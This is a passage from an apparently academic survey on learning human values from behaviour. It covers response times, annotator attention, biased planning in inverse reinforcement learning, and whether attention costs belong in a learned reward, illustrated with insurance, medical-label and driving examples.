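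Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference of people with different tastes. Suppose b is 1, nine people prefer X to Y by 0.5, and one prefers Y to X by 6. X gets about 66 percent of the votes, although the group prefers Y by 0.15 on average. The person with the strong preference answers more than five times as fast, which shows how strong that preference is. Echenique and colleagues prove that a suitable weighted average of the choices, with weights based on response times, converges to the group's average preference even if each person makes only one choice. Their method outperformed estimates based only on choices, both on simulated data and on real choices between sums of money at different dates.

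The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they all require equally strong evidence before choosing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also finds that response times provide information that votes lack, and it too uses one fixed boundary. This assumption is doubtful if people decide how closely to examine the options.

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) analyzes how people behave when they know how hard a problem is and choose when to stop thinking about it. They answer easy problems quickly because the evidence is clear. They also answer very hard problems quickly, because further thought isn't worth the effort. For example, if a correct answer is worth as much to someone as avoiding 60 seconds of thought, the model gives these average times for problems of different difficulty.

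| Chance of choosing correctly | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 seconds |
| 90% | 7.9 seconds |
| 80% | 7.7 seconds |
| 60% | 3.0 seconds |

A quick answer can therefore mean that the difference was obvious or that the person gave up. Gonçalves (2026) adds in a later version of the paper that response times rise steadily with difficulty if people don't adjust how long they think. To interpret response times, an analyst needs to know whether the annotators made this adjustment.

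Kaufmann and colleagues ran the only test here on real comparisons of language-model answers. They used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers, and treated each person's faster answers as stronger preferences, but this did not produce a better reward model. The annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Measuring preference strength by agreement among the four annotators of each pair instead raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement doesn't reveal differences that annotators overlook, because four people who all miss an error can agree that the wrong answer is better.

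### Incentives and attentive annotators

Gonçalves proposes comparing the difficulty of problems with the same amount at stake by paying people slightly more for choosing one of the options. In a hard problem, people are less sure which option is better, so a small bonus changes more of their choices. This avoids the ambiguity of response times, but it would not by itself distinguish answers that are close in quality from answers whose difference is hard to see, since someone who knows that two answers are equally good will also take the bonus.

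A more direct test would pay people more for being right. Votes should then move towards the better answer if the difference was hard to notice, and stay nearly even if the answers are close in quality. This requires some way to check which answer is better, and the extra pay may not be enough to make people look more carefully. *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) proves that for any task on which people make an effort, there is a more complex one on which they make less effort, however large the reward.

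Companies can also try to measure how careful each annotator is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies payment based on questions with known answers. Such questions are hard to find when annotators can reasonably disagree, so Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or flips a coin. They show that, as the number of checks grows, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than an all-or-nothing bonus.

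People often change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They could have answered at random on 40 percent of occasions and followed a firm preference on the rest. They could also have paid full attention throughout and had an 80 percent chance of choosing their usual favorite each time, which would produce the same 68 percent. A consistency check also fails to catch someone who always chooses the longer answer, because that person's choices are perfectly consistent.

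Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate attentiveness from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, whom a company can't easily ask to repeat comparisons. They generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness a chooses it with probability

1/2 + a·(μ − 1/2)

A user with a = 1 judges carefully and chooses the stronger model with probability μ, while a user with a = 0 picks at random. If μ is 0.7, the careful user chooses the stronger model 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the user who picks at random. Cai and Li keep only the labels from users who seem attentive.

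The method has the same identification problem as before. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 and a = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, and in their main analysis they assume that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user with unusual tastes who prefers the weaker model's style would then appear inattentive, and the company would discard that user's preferences.

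These methods estimate one level of care per person, but whether a difference is hidden depends on the pair being compared. For example, even the most careful annotators may miss a medical error that is hard to notice. Horter and colleagues observe that earlier work also adjusted β for the annotator or the general situation, not for individual judgments.

### Questions that direct attention

A system can also tell people what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this with a robot that learns from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from people. The robot detects which features the person taught poorly, then asks them to choose between two movements that differ in those features. It also says that it is uncertain about these features and asks the person to focus on them.

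Merker and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model with a separate β for each feature. When there is no explanation, they assume the person considers all features equally. When there is one, they set β to zero for every feature it doesn't mention. They also change the robot's beliefs before it asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, starts over on the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones don't matter.

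In simulations without explanations, the changed beliefs improved performance over a standard method of choosing questions by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the changed beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and they worked better together than separately. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

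This is good evidence that people can answer better when they know what to look for, but the study was an easy test. The researchers told participants what the robot should do and showed them examples of good movements, so it tested whether people could communicate a reward they had been given, not whether the robot could learn the participants' own values. The robot also had reliable information about which features the earlier teaching had missed. In the medical example, a system could point annotators to the dose only if it already had some indication that doses mattered and that people were overlooking them.

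Directing attention can also remove useful information. In some simulations, after many questions, robots that gave explanations did worse than robots that didn't. If people consider only the distance between the mug and a person, their answers show that more distance is better, but not how much they would let the mug tilt to achieve it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest having people consider more features as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't yet tested when to do this.

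## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

A person who labels a pair of answers makes one choice, while someone who shows a robot how to drive through traffic makes hundreds, and each action changes what they can do next. The driver can also make more kinds of mistakes, such as overlooking a car or planning only a few seconds ahead.

Researchers extend the Boltzmann model to demonstrations by replacing the value of an option with Q(s,a), the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act well afterwards:

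π(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,c))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second line is a form of the Bellman equation. The model therefore assumes that people correctly foresee every action's consequences, however distant, and then make random errors when choosing.

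### What a wrong error model costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much this assumption harms reward inference when it is false. They simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inferred one against it. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, lowering the discount factor γ makes a simulated person short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. A program then took up to 30 of the person's actions in a small random environment and updated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

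When the program assumed a Boltzmann model with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior. Knowing the type of bias helped a great deal, in many cases even when the program was wrong about the bias's strength. The program also did better than it did with the Boltzmann model when it confused planning only a few steps ahead with heavily discounting the future, which are both kinds of short-sightedness.

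A bias can make a person's reward easier to infer if the program models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so the program learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged too. Their behavior gave the program 0.70 nats of information, about half of what it needed to identify the reward with certainty.

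In 2022 Ghosal and colleagues got better results from the Boltzmann model by estimating β first. Their simulated people first pursued four rewards that the program had been given, which let it fit β. It then inferred an unknown reward from new demonstrations. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the program acts as well as it would if given the true reward and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. For people who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the best moment of an experience, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with the fitted β. With the correct model of both biases it was 0.05, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 is well within the margin of error.

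Fitting β didn't help with optimistic people. The best β for them varied too much from one reward to another, so the value fitted on the known tasks didn't carry over to new ones. When people had only one of the other two biases, the fitted model did better than the model with β = 1 but often still much worse than the correct model.

The two studies are compatible because one fixed β at a high value and the other estimated it. Suppose a nearby shop is worth 1 to a person and a distant one is worth 3, but the person never thinks far enough ahead to choose the distant shop and goes to the nearby one five times. A program initially assigns equal probability to the true values and to the same values swapped. Each visit multiplies the odds in favor of the swapped values by exp(2β). With β = 10, the odds after five visits are e¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the wrong values.

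Now suppose the program first observed the person in known tasks with the same gap in value. There the person chose the better shop 55 percent of the time, because it was sometimes the nearby one. The fitted β is then 0.1, and the odds for the wrong answer are only about 2.7 to 1. The program still favors the wrong answer, but other evidence could easily correct it. A program with a model of short-sightedness would infer nothing about the distant shop from the visits.

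The studies also scored errors differently. Chan and colleagues used a measure that grows without limit as a program becomes more confident in a wrong answer, whereas regret depends only on how well the program acts on its average estimate.

Ghosal and colleagues proved why it is safer to guess β too low than too high. If a person's choice earns L less than the best one available, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·L) under the true reward. If β is high, one bad mistake can therefore almost rule out the true reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β.

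The researchers also tested seven real people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from these demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons between two routes, which people found easy. The researchers told the participants which rewards to pursue, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find out what people want for themselves.

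### Mistakes that repeat

Under the Boltzmann model, a person's earlier actions don't help predict their next one once the reward and the current state are known. If someone has walked to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, addressed this by applying the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. A policy π is a rule for what to do in every state, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The probability that a person follows a policy is

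p(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

The program starts with these probabilities and updates them as it observes actions. After four days on route A, policies that favor route A become much more likely, so the program predicts route A on the fifth day. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another.

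They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model, which adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes, did nearly as well as a program trained on other recordings of human play. Automated teammates trained with the new model also cooperated better with simulated human players than teammates trained with the Boltzmann model did. However, teammates that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so this advantage may not come from adapting to each partner.

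Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the reward was known and left reward inference for later work. In principle, the change also affects what can be inferred about a person's values. The Boltzmann model treats each morning on route A as new evidence that the person prefers it, but if the person has a habit, the four mornings reflect a single choice. Their model doesn't explain where the habit comes from. Under rational inattention, the person might keep taking route A because it never seemed worth finding out about route B, and they would reconsider if the possible savings grew.

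### False beliefs and temptation

Earlier work tried to infer a person's mistakes and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same person would have preferred the $110, because $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23.

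Evans and colleagues imagined a person who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A naive person doesn't foresee the temptation, while a sophisticated one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their program used Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, random noise and foresight all at once. In one example, the person chose donuts twice and reached the cafe once by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 59 percent that they preferred the cafe, whereas a model without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

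The researchers then showed the same three trips to 50 people, of whom 54 percent thought the diner preferred the cafe, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The diner was imaginary, so the experiment tests whether the program reasons about others as people do, not whether it would be right about a real diner.

A single route often has several good explanations. A person who took a longer route past a closed noodle shop may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. Both the people and the program treated a false belief as something a person happens to have. Under rational inattention, the person would be more likely to check whether the shop is open if the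 walk is long.

### Learning the biases from data

Researchers can't list every human bias, so a program might learn from demonstrations how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on simulated people. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that it is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward fits the behavior of a person whose planning ignores rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows the reward in some of the tasks or that people plan nearly optimally.

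They simulated twelve kinds of people moving through grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned, and the program then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce their behavior. The table shows what fraction of the maximum reward the program would earn by acting on what it inferred.

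| How the program modeled people's planning | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned by starting from optimal planning and adjusting | 86.4% |

Learning therefore beat both standard assumptions, but the network was an imperfect planner. For optimal people, the program earned 98.1 percent with an exact planner and 86.9 percent with the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. That seems too strong, since the loss is about 11 percentage points and the gain over the Boltzmann assumption is about 10. The exact planner also did very badly when its assumption was wrong, earning only 8.7 percent for people who were optimal except for Boltzmann noise.

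The most important result for value learning came when the program learned planning and rewards together without starting from optimal planning. It earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum reward on average, yet it correctly predicted the actions of optimal people in new grids 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the program that started from optimal planning. As with Turlo and colleagues' simulated shoppers, choosing the model that predicted best would have meant choosing the one with the wrong values.

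### Drivers who overlook things

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver tends to ignore. They build on a theory from cognitive science in which people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings that contains only some of the objects. The driver then acts as though nothing else were there. The probability that they use a picture containing the set of objects C is

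p(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward that the resulting plan earns in the real scene. |C| is the number of objects in the picture and represents mental effort. H(C) adds a weight for each kind of object the driver tends to notice or ignore, such as −10 for every patch of ice.

To estimate these weights, the program works out the best plan for every possible picture and calculates how likely that plan is to produce the observed actions. It multiplies that likelihood by the probability that the driver would use that picture. The sum over all pictures is the probability of the observed behavior, and the program searches for the weights that maximize it.

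Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The program recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less well. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and, because the trip ends, misses the 100 points for reaching the goal. If overlooking a car leads to a crash, the log odds of noticing it are therefore nearly 200 plus its weight. The weights ranged from −50 to 50, so every driver would almost certainly notice the car, and the weight would be hard to infer from their behavior.

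They then asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignores ice by inferring that the driver likes it. The simulated driver drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting reward model produced a much more erratic driver who mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This shows that a plausible reward cannot always explain behavior caused by inattention. However, they picked the scene to make this point and allowed only a bonus for driving on ice, so a more flexible reward might have fitted better.

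The largest test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a simulated driver who noticed only one of them at a time controlled the remaining car. The program recovered the attention weights of 215 such drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The test did not measure any real driver's attention. Like inverse bounded rational control, the method assumes the reward is known, and the researchers leave inferring the reward and the attention weights together for future work.

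Attention in this model is partly a sensible choice, because drivers favor pictures that lead to good plans. But their attention isn't optimal, since habits pull them towards worse pictures and some randomness remains even without habits. The penalty on attention also depends on the number of objects, not on mutual information. The biggest difference from rational inattention is that V(C) depends on the actual scene. Drivers are less likely to overlook ice that would send them into a parked car than harmless ice, even though they would have to look at both to tell them apart. Under rational inattention, what people look for depends on their prior, so they can miss a danger because they had no reason to expect it.

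### Limited planning

People can also see everything relevant and still not work out what follows from it. A chess player, for example, sees the whole board but can't examine every line of play. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models such a person as running a good planning method but stopping early, after a number of steps called the budget. The model estimates how often each budget occurs in each group of people, and can estimate the reward at the same time.

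Suppose a person prefers an orange star to a blue one. They take the orange star when the path to it is obvious, but settle for the blue one when that path is hard to find. If the path is the same length in both cases, the Boltzmann model predicts the same choice probabilities. A limited attention budget explains the difference, and a program that accounted for this could help by pointing out the path.

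| Task | Whose behavior | Correct predictions with inferred budgets | Correct predictions with the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | Simulated | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann) |
| Which color a speaker meant, with players grouped by skill | Human | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) |
| Which color a speaker meant, with games grouped by difficulty | Human | 82.7% | 83.5% (Boltzmann) |
| Next move in chess, with players grouped by rating | Human | 44.2% | 43.8% (a search model with a different adjustable setting) |

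The large improvement in the maze is unsurprising, because Jacob and colleagues created the simulated people with the same model. The program recovered the simulated people's budgets almost perfectly but still mispredicted most moves, which the researchers attribute to errors in the inferred rewards.

The language data came from 948 games in which one person described a color and another picked it out of three. A speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purplish, because a listener who took "purple" literally might pick the wrong one. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. Jacob and colleagues inferred that people reasoned this way only in the hardest games and that the weakest players never did. The findings are plausible, but the predictions were hardly better than those of a model without such reasoning, which was right 83.3 percent of the time.

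In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. These correlations don't establish that people plan more when it is worthwhile. More time allows longer planning whether or not people choose its length well, and chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so the opponent's rating may simply reflect the player's own skill. The model doesn't include an account of how people choose their budgets, so it can't predict how much longer someone would think if the stakes doubled, as rational inattention can once we know the cost of information.

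### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of acting stays the same during observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. It proves what a program can infer about two kinds of learner but doesn't test these results on real or simulated behavior.

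The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice falls to zero over time. Regret is the reward from always taking the best action minus the reward the person earned. A program that assumes the person's latest choice is their favorite will do almost as well as the person. But it can't learn how much they like anything else. If someone always watches thrillers, the program can't tell whether they love thrillers and hate comedies or enjoy both equally.

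The second kind of learner chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own reward that become accurate over time. If the program knows β, it can work out how much the options differ in value from how often the person chooses each one. The person's early experiments distort the result, but this matters less as they make more choices. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the program's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root. This works only once the person has tried every option, and the guarantee is weak for options they rarely choose. As in Chan and colleagues' simulations, a person who makes some mistakes reveals more about their reward than one who makes none.

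Both kinds of learner eventually discover what they like, but a rationally inattentive person may not. Suppose a viewer expects documentaries to be dull and decides that trying one isn't worth an evening. If they would have loved documentaries, they enjoy each evening a little less than they could, and their estimate never improves. This viewer fits neither description, so the guarantees don't apply, and a program that relied on the guarantees would conclude that the viewer dislikes documentaries.

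## Whether inattention is an error or part of what a person values

Suppose a program infers that the viewer who never tries documentaries would love them, but that skipping them was sensible given what the viewer believed. The program could start recommending documentaries or leave the viewer alone, and better inference won't settle which it should do. In the Shannon model, people maximize the value of what they get minus the cost of information. A value learner could maximize that whole difference, or only the value of what people get.

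Xing's deliberative reward leaves out the cost of attention. The argument for this is that people who missed something important would choose differently if they knew about it, and would stand by the informed choice. Only the cost of attention kept them from making that choice, so an AI system meant to serve them should disregard it.

Two cases help test this argument. A customer renewing home insurance skips the terms of a rival plan because reading them is tedious. An annotator paid per label skims two medical answers and misses a dangerous dose in one of them.

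### What people choose when informed

If someone points out the dose, the annotator will almost certainly change the label, because changing it takes no effort. The insurance customer is harder to predict, since they might read every clause and still keep the old plan.

*Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* (Woodford, 2017) defends the informed choice as the right target and describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky that tried to observe it. American consumers chose between efficient and ordinary light bulbs, and those who were shown facts about energy costs were much more willing to buy the efficient ones. Treating these informed choices as true preferences, Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that a modest subsidy for efficient bulbs would make people better off, while a ban on ordinary bulbs would make them worse off.

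Information can change choices without correcting any belief. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose either money plus a lottery ticket or a bundle of coins and colored boxes, each worth a set amount of cash. Telling people what one item was worth made their choices 69 percent more responsive to that item, and the effect was just as large among people who already knew its value. Responsiveness to the other items fell by 10 percent.

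Participants also thought the lottery ticket had a 27 percent chance of winning, when the true chance was about 10 percent. Telling them the true odds raised the share choosing the ticket by 5.1 percentage points, even though the odds were worse than they had thought, because it drew their attention to the lottery. An analyst who treated their choices after learning the odds as informed would infer that people like worse odds. The facts about light bulbs may likewise have changed choices partly by drawing attention to energy costs. To correct for this effect, Conlon informs separate groups about different attributes and compares how strongly each group responds to the one it heard about. This method recovered the relative value of coins and boxes to within 11 percent.

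### Which choice people stand by

People can wish they had made the informed choice without wishing they had put in the effort to become informed. A customer who discovers an exclusion after a flood will wish they had bought the other plan, but may still be glad they don't spend their evenings reading contracts. The annotator would agree that the corrected label is better, but not necessarily that they should have spent five unpaid minutes finding the error.

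Asking people which of their choices they endorse doesn't fully settle whether inattention is an error or part of what they value. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that a choice between two earlier choices is just another choice, made in its own circumstances. Giving it more authority than the earlier ones requires a judgment that choices alone can't justify.

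Bernheim and Rangel's alternative is to respect a person's choices only where those choices are consistent. Option x counts as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the choice depends on something like the order of a list, the two options stay unranked. They then discard choices in which people misperceived their options, including through inattention. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

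This suggests filtering out choices made by people who missed the relevant facts. A company could ask annotators what dose each answer recommended and discard labels from those who can't say. An insurer could quiz customers about exclusions. However, a customer who skips the terms knows they are taking a chance, unlike the pedestrian. Their purchase may be good evidence of how much they dislike reading terms, even though it is poor evidence of which plan suits them.

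Without such a filter, the criterion can rank options wrongly. If a customer never notices plan B when plan A is listed, they will always choose A, and the criterion will rank A above B even if they would prefer B. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites an earlier proof that this kind of error can occur under limited attention. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* raises a separate concern that the ends people choose may make their lives worse, for example by leading to an early death.

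### Three possible targets

Suppose the rival insurance plan is worth $100 more to the customer than the old one, or $100 less if an exclusion applies to their house. The customer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival plan is better, but based on records of similar houses, the chance is 80 percent. Reading the terms would settle the question, but the customer would dislike the tedium as much as losing $40.

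An AI assistant that knows the records could aim for fully informed utility, which counts only how good the final plan is. It could instead subtract the effort of reading from that utility, or also evaluate everything using the customer's prior.

| What the assistant does | Fully informed utility | Utility net of attention costs | Net utility under the customer's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old plan | $0 | $0 | **$0** |
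| Switches to the rival plan | $60 | **$60** | −$40 |
| Has the customer read the terms and choose | **$80** | $40 | −$10 |

The best action is different for each target. Under fully informed utility, it is best to have the customer read, because that target ignores the tedium. If the tedium is subtracted, switching without reading is best. Judged by the customer's own beliefs, it is best to do nothing.

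The customer's prior is the least attractive of the three when the assistant knows better, because using it can preserve a mistake forever. *Learning Through Noticing* models farmers who choose what to notice optimally given their beliefs, yet can fail to learn from their own harvests that something they ignore matters. But overriding someone's beliefs without telling them is also objectionable, and it is unnecessary here, because if the assistant mentions the 80 percent figure and the customer believes it, their own updated beliefs will favor switching too.

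The disagreement disappears if the assistant can check the exclusion without bothering the customer. Choosing the right plan is then worth $80 by the true odds and $30 by the customer's prior, so the assistant would choose that plan under every target. The choice of target matters most when only the person can supply the missing information.

The annotator's fully informed utility would favor the answer with the safe dose. Utility calculated under the annotator's own prior would favor longer answers if the annotator expects those to be better. Subtracting the effort of paying attention would favor answers that are quick to judge. This makes some sense for patients, who have to read the answer they get, but they don't have to compare two answers, so the effort of comparing shouldn't count against either one.

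### Whether the cost is real

Subtracting attention costs also requires knowing how large they really are. In Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, a person who does nothing receives a default option, and acts as if choosing anything else had a cost γ. Their actual welfare from choosing option x is

u(x) − s·γ

where s is the share of the cost that truly makes them worse off. If they dread the paperwork and are right to, s is 1. If they simply forgot, s is 0. Choices can reveal u and γ, but not s.

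Suppose an employee keeps a default worth $150 less to them than the best option, and the cost γ is $200. Forcing them to choose makes them $50 worse off if the whole cost is real and $150 better off if none of it is. Goldin and Reck prove that, across a population, forcing everyone to choose can be the best possible policy or the worst, depending on s.

For one firm's retirement savings plan, the model implied that forcing employees to choose a savings rate was best if less than 8 percent of the implied cost of choosing was real, or about $160 for the median employee. Above that, the best policy was a default that few people would want to change. The total implied cost for the median employee is therefore about $2,000, which seems far too much for choosing a savings rate. But even if nine-tenths of it were illusory, the firm should still not force a choice. This assumes that employees who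 choose pick the savings rate that is best for them.

The same question arises in insurance. *Rationalizations and Mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) considers removing a plan that is worse than another in every respect. If the costs of attention and switching are entirely real, removing the plan can only hurt the people on it, who would already have switched if it had been worth the trouble. If the costs are mostly illusory, removing it moves them to a better plan at little or no loss. The Medicare estimates assume the costs are real, since they count all the effort saved on research as a gain. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) warns that the opposite assumption, treating people's information as free, overstates how much they benefit from it.

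Whether a cost is real is a separate question from whether it belongs in the learned reward. The annotator's cost is almost entirely real, since the time spent checking one label could be spent earning money from the next. A reward model should still leave this cost out, because the labels are supposed to describe the answers, but the company should count it when setting pay.

### Why behavior alone can't settle it

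The missing share s is one instance of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the process that turns a person's reward into behavior a planner. Even if an AI system already knew what the person would do in every situation, every reward would fit that behavior when paired with some planner.

A customer who keeps an old insurance plan might care about nothing and keep it by rote, value keeping it for its own sake, or want the opposite of everything they do and choose wrongly every time. Whatever the AI system does, the system's loss is at least half the largest possible loss under at least one reward compatible with the customer's behavior.

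When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behavior. The odd explanations above are only slightly longer than that minimum. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

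A sensible explanation needs more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that a preference for simplicity favors the odd explanations. They give informal arguments for this claim but leave it as a conjecture. They prove the result about opposite rewards, provided that the programming language can express such reversals briefly.

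Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. Asking people to identify their own mistakes can't fully replace these assumptions. They cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

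Optimal attention is an assumption of this kind. If someone's choices vary with the true state, this assumption rules out that they care about nothing, because they would not have made the effort to learn the state. It also rules out that they want the opposite of what they choose, because they would have used what they learned to choose differently. Recovering their values still requires knowing their prior.

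### What supports assuming optimal attention

The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where people look more closely when the reward is higher. But the experimenters could recognize mistakes only because they assumed that participants wanted the reward. That assumption is hardly controversial, but an equally safe one about what people want from medical advice is much harder to find.

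Other experiments count against the assumption that people manage their attention well. Bronchetti and colleagues offered 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a survey days or weeks later, and measured what they would pay for reminder emails. With a bonus of $3 or $4, reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points, so each extra dollar of bonus should have raised what workers would pay by about 29 cents. It raised it by only 7. Overall, workers underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 percent. Paid annotators do similar work, so it would be risky to assume that they manage their attention well.

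Costly attention also doesn't explain mistakes that people make when they know the facts. Before Conlon gave participants any information, their choices responded between 25 and 89 percent less to some items than to the one they noticed most, although a dollar in any item was worth the same. The pattern was much the same among people who could correctly state what every item was worth. The effort of using a known fact doesn't explain this either, because a rationally inattentive person would assume an average value for anything they didn't check, while Conlon's participants tended to leave it out. Temptation is another exception, since someone can eat a donut knowing that they will regret it.

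Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend resource rationality, the broader assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and computation. They suggest that it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because, unlike a preference for simplicity, it favors explanations in which people's behavior makes sense. It also makes testable predictions about which mistakes to expect. Woodford similarly proposes inferring people's goals by assuming that their rules of thumb serve those goals about as well as any other rules that need no more information.

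Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this will work. Habits may be efficient only in the environments where humans evolved, and only for reproductive fitness rather than people's own goals. This is a serious objection to explaining every bias as efficient, but it matters less for a choice such as whether to read an insurance contract, where people can weigh the effort against their own goals. Even there, the assumption that inattention is efficient rests partly on a decision to interpret people charitably, and an AI system should give up that assumption when someone neglects facts they know.

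### Values that don't share a scale

All of these targets assume that a person already has a fixed utility function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and sometimes can't say which option is better overall. One of their examples is the choice between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. A utility function has to rank one above the other or assign them equal utility.

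More attention may not help when an annotator has not yet formed a preference. Suppose an annotator compares a blunt answer to a dying patient with a gentler but less complete one. They might understand both fully and still have no preference until they decide how to weigh honesty against kindness. Two careful annotators could decide differently, and so could the same annotator on different days. The deliberative reward would then depend on how the deliberation went.

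Evenly split votes can therefore come from incomparable values as well as from close values or hidden differences. Making a small improvement to one answer helps to tell these apart. Correcting a spelling mistake should tip the choice if an annotator finds the two answers exactly equal, but it probably won't if one answer is more honest and the other is kinder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose separately modeling how a person judges each option by each value, then combines those judgments where possible, and finally acts. A program using this model could leave some pairs of options unranked. The researchers accept that utility functions are useful approximations in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing between insurance plans is probably such a task, because most of what matters has a price, but judging a chatbot's answers to every kind of question is not.
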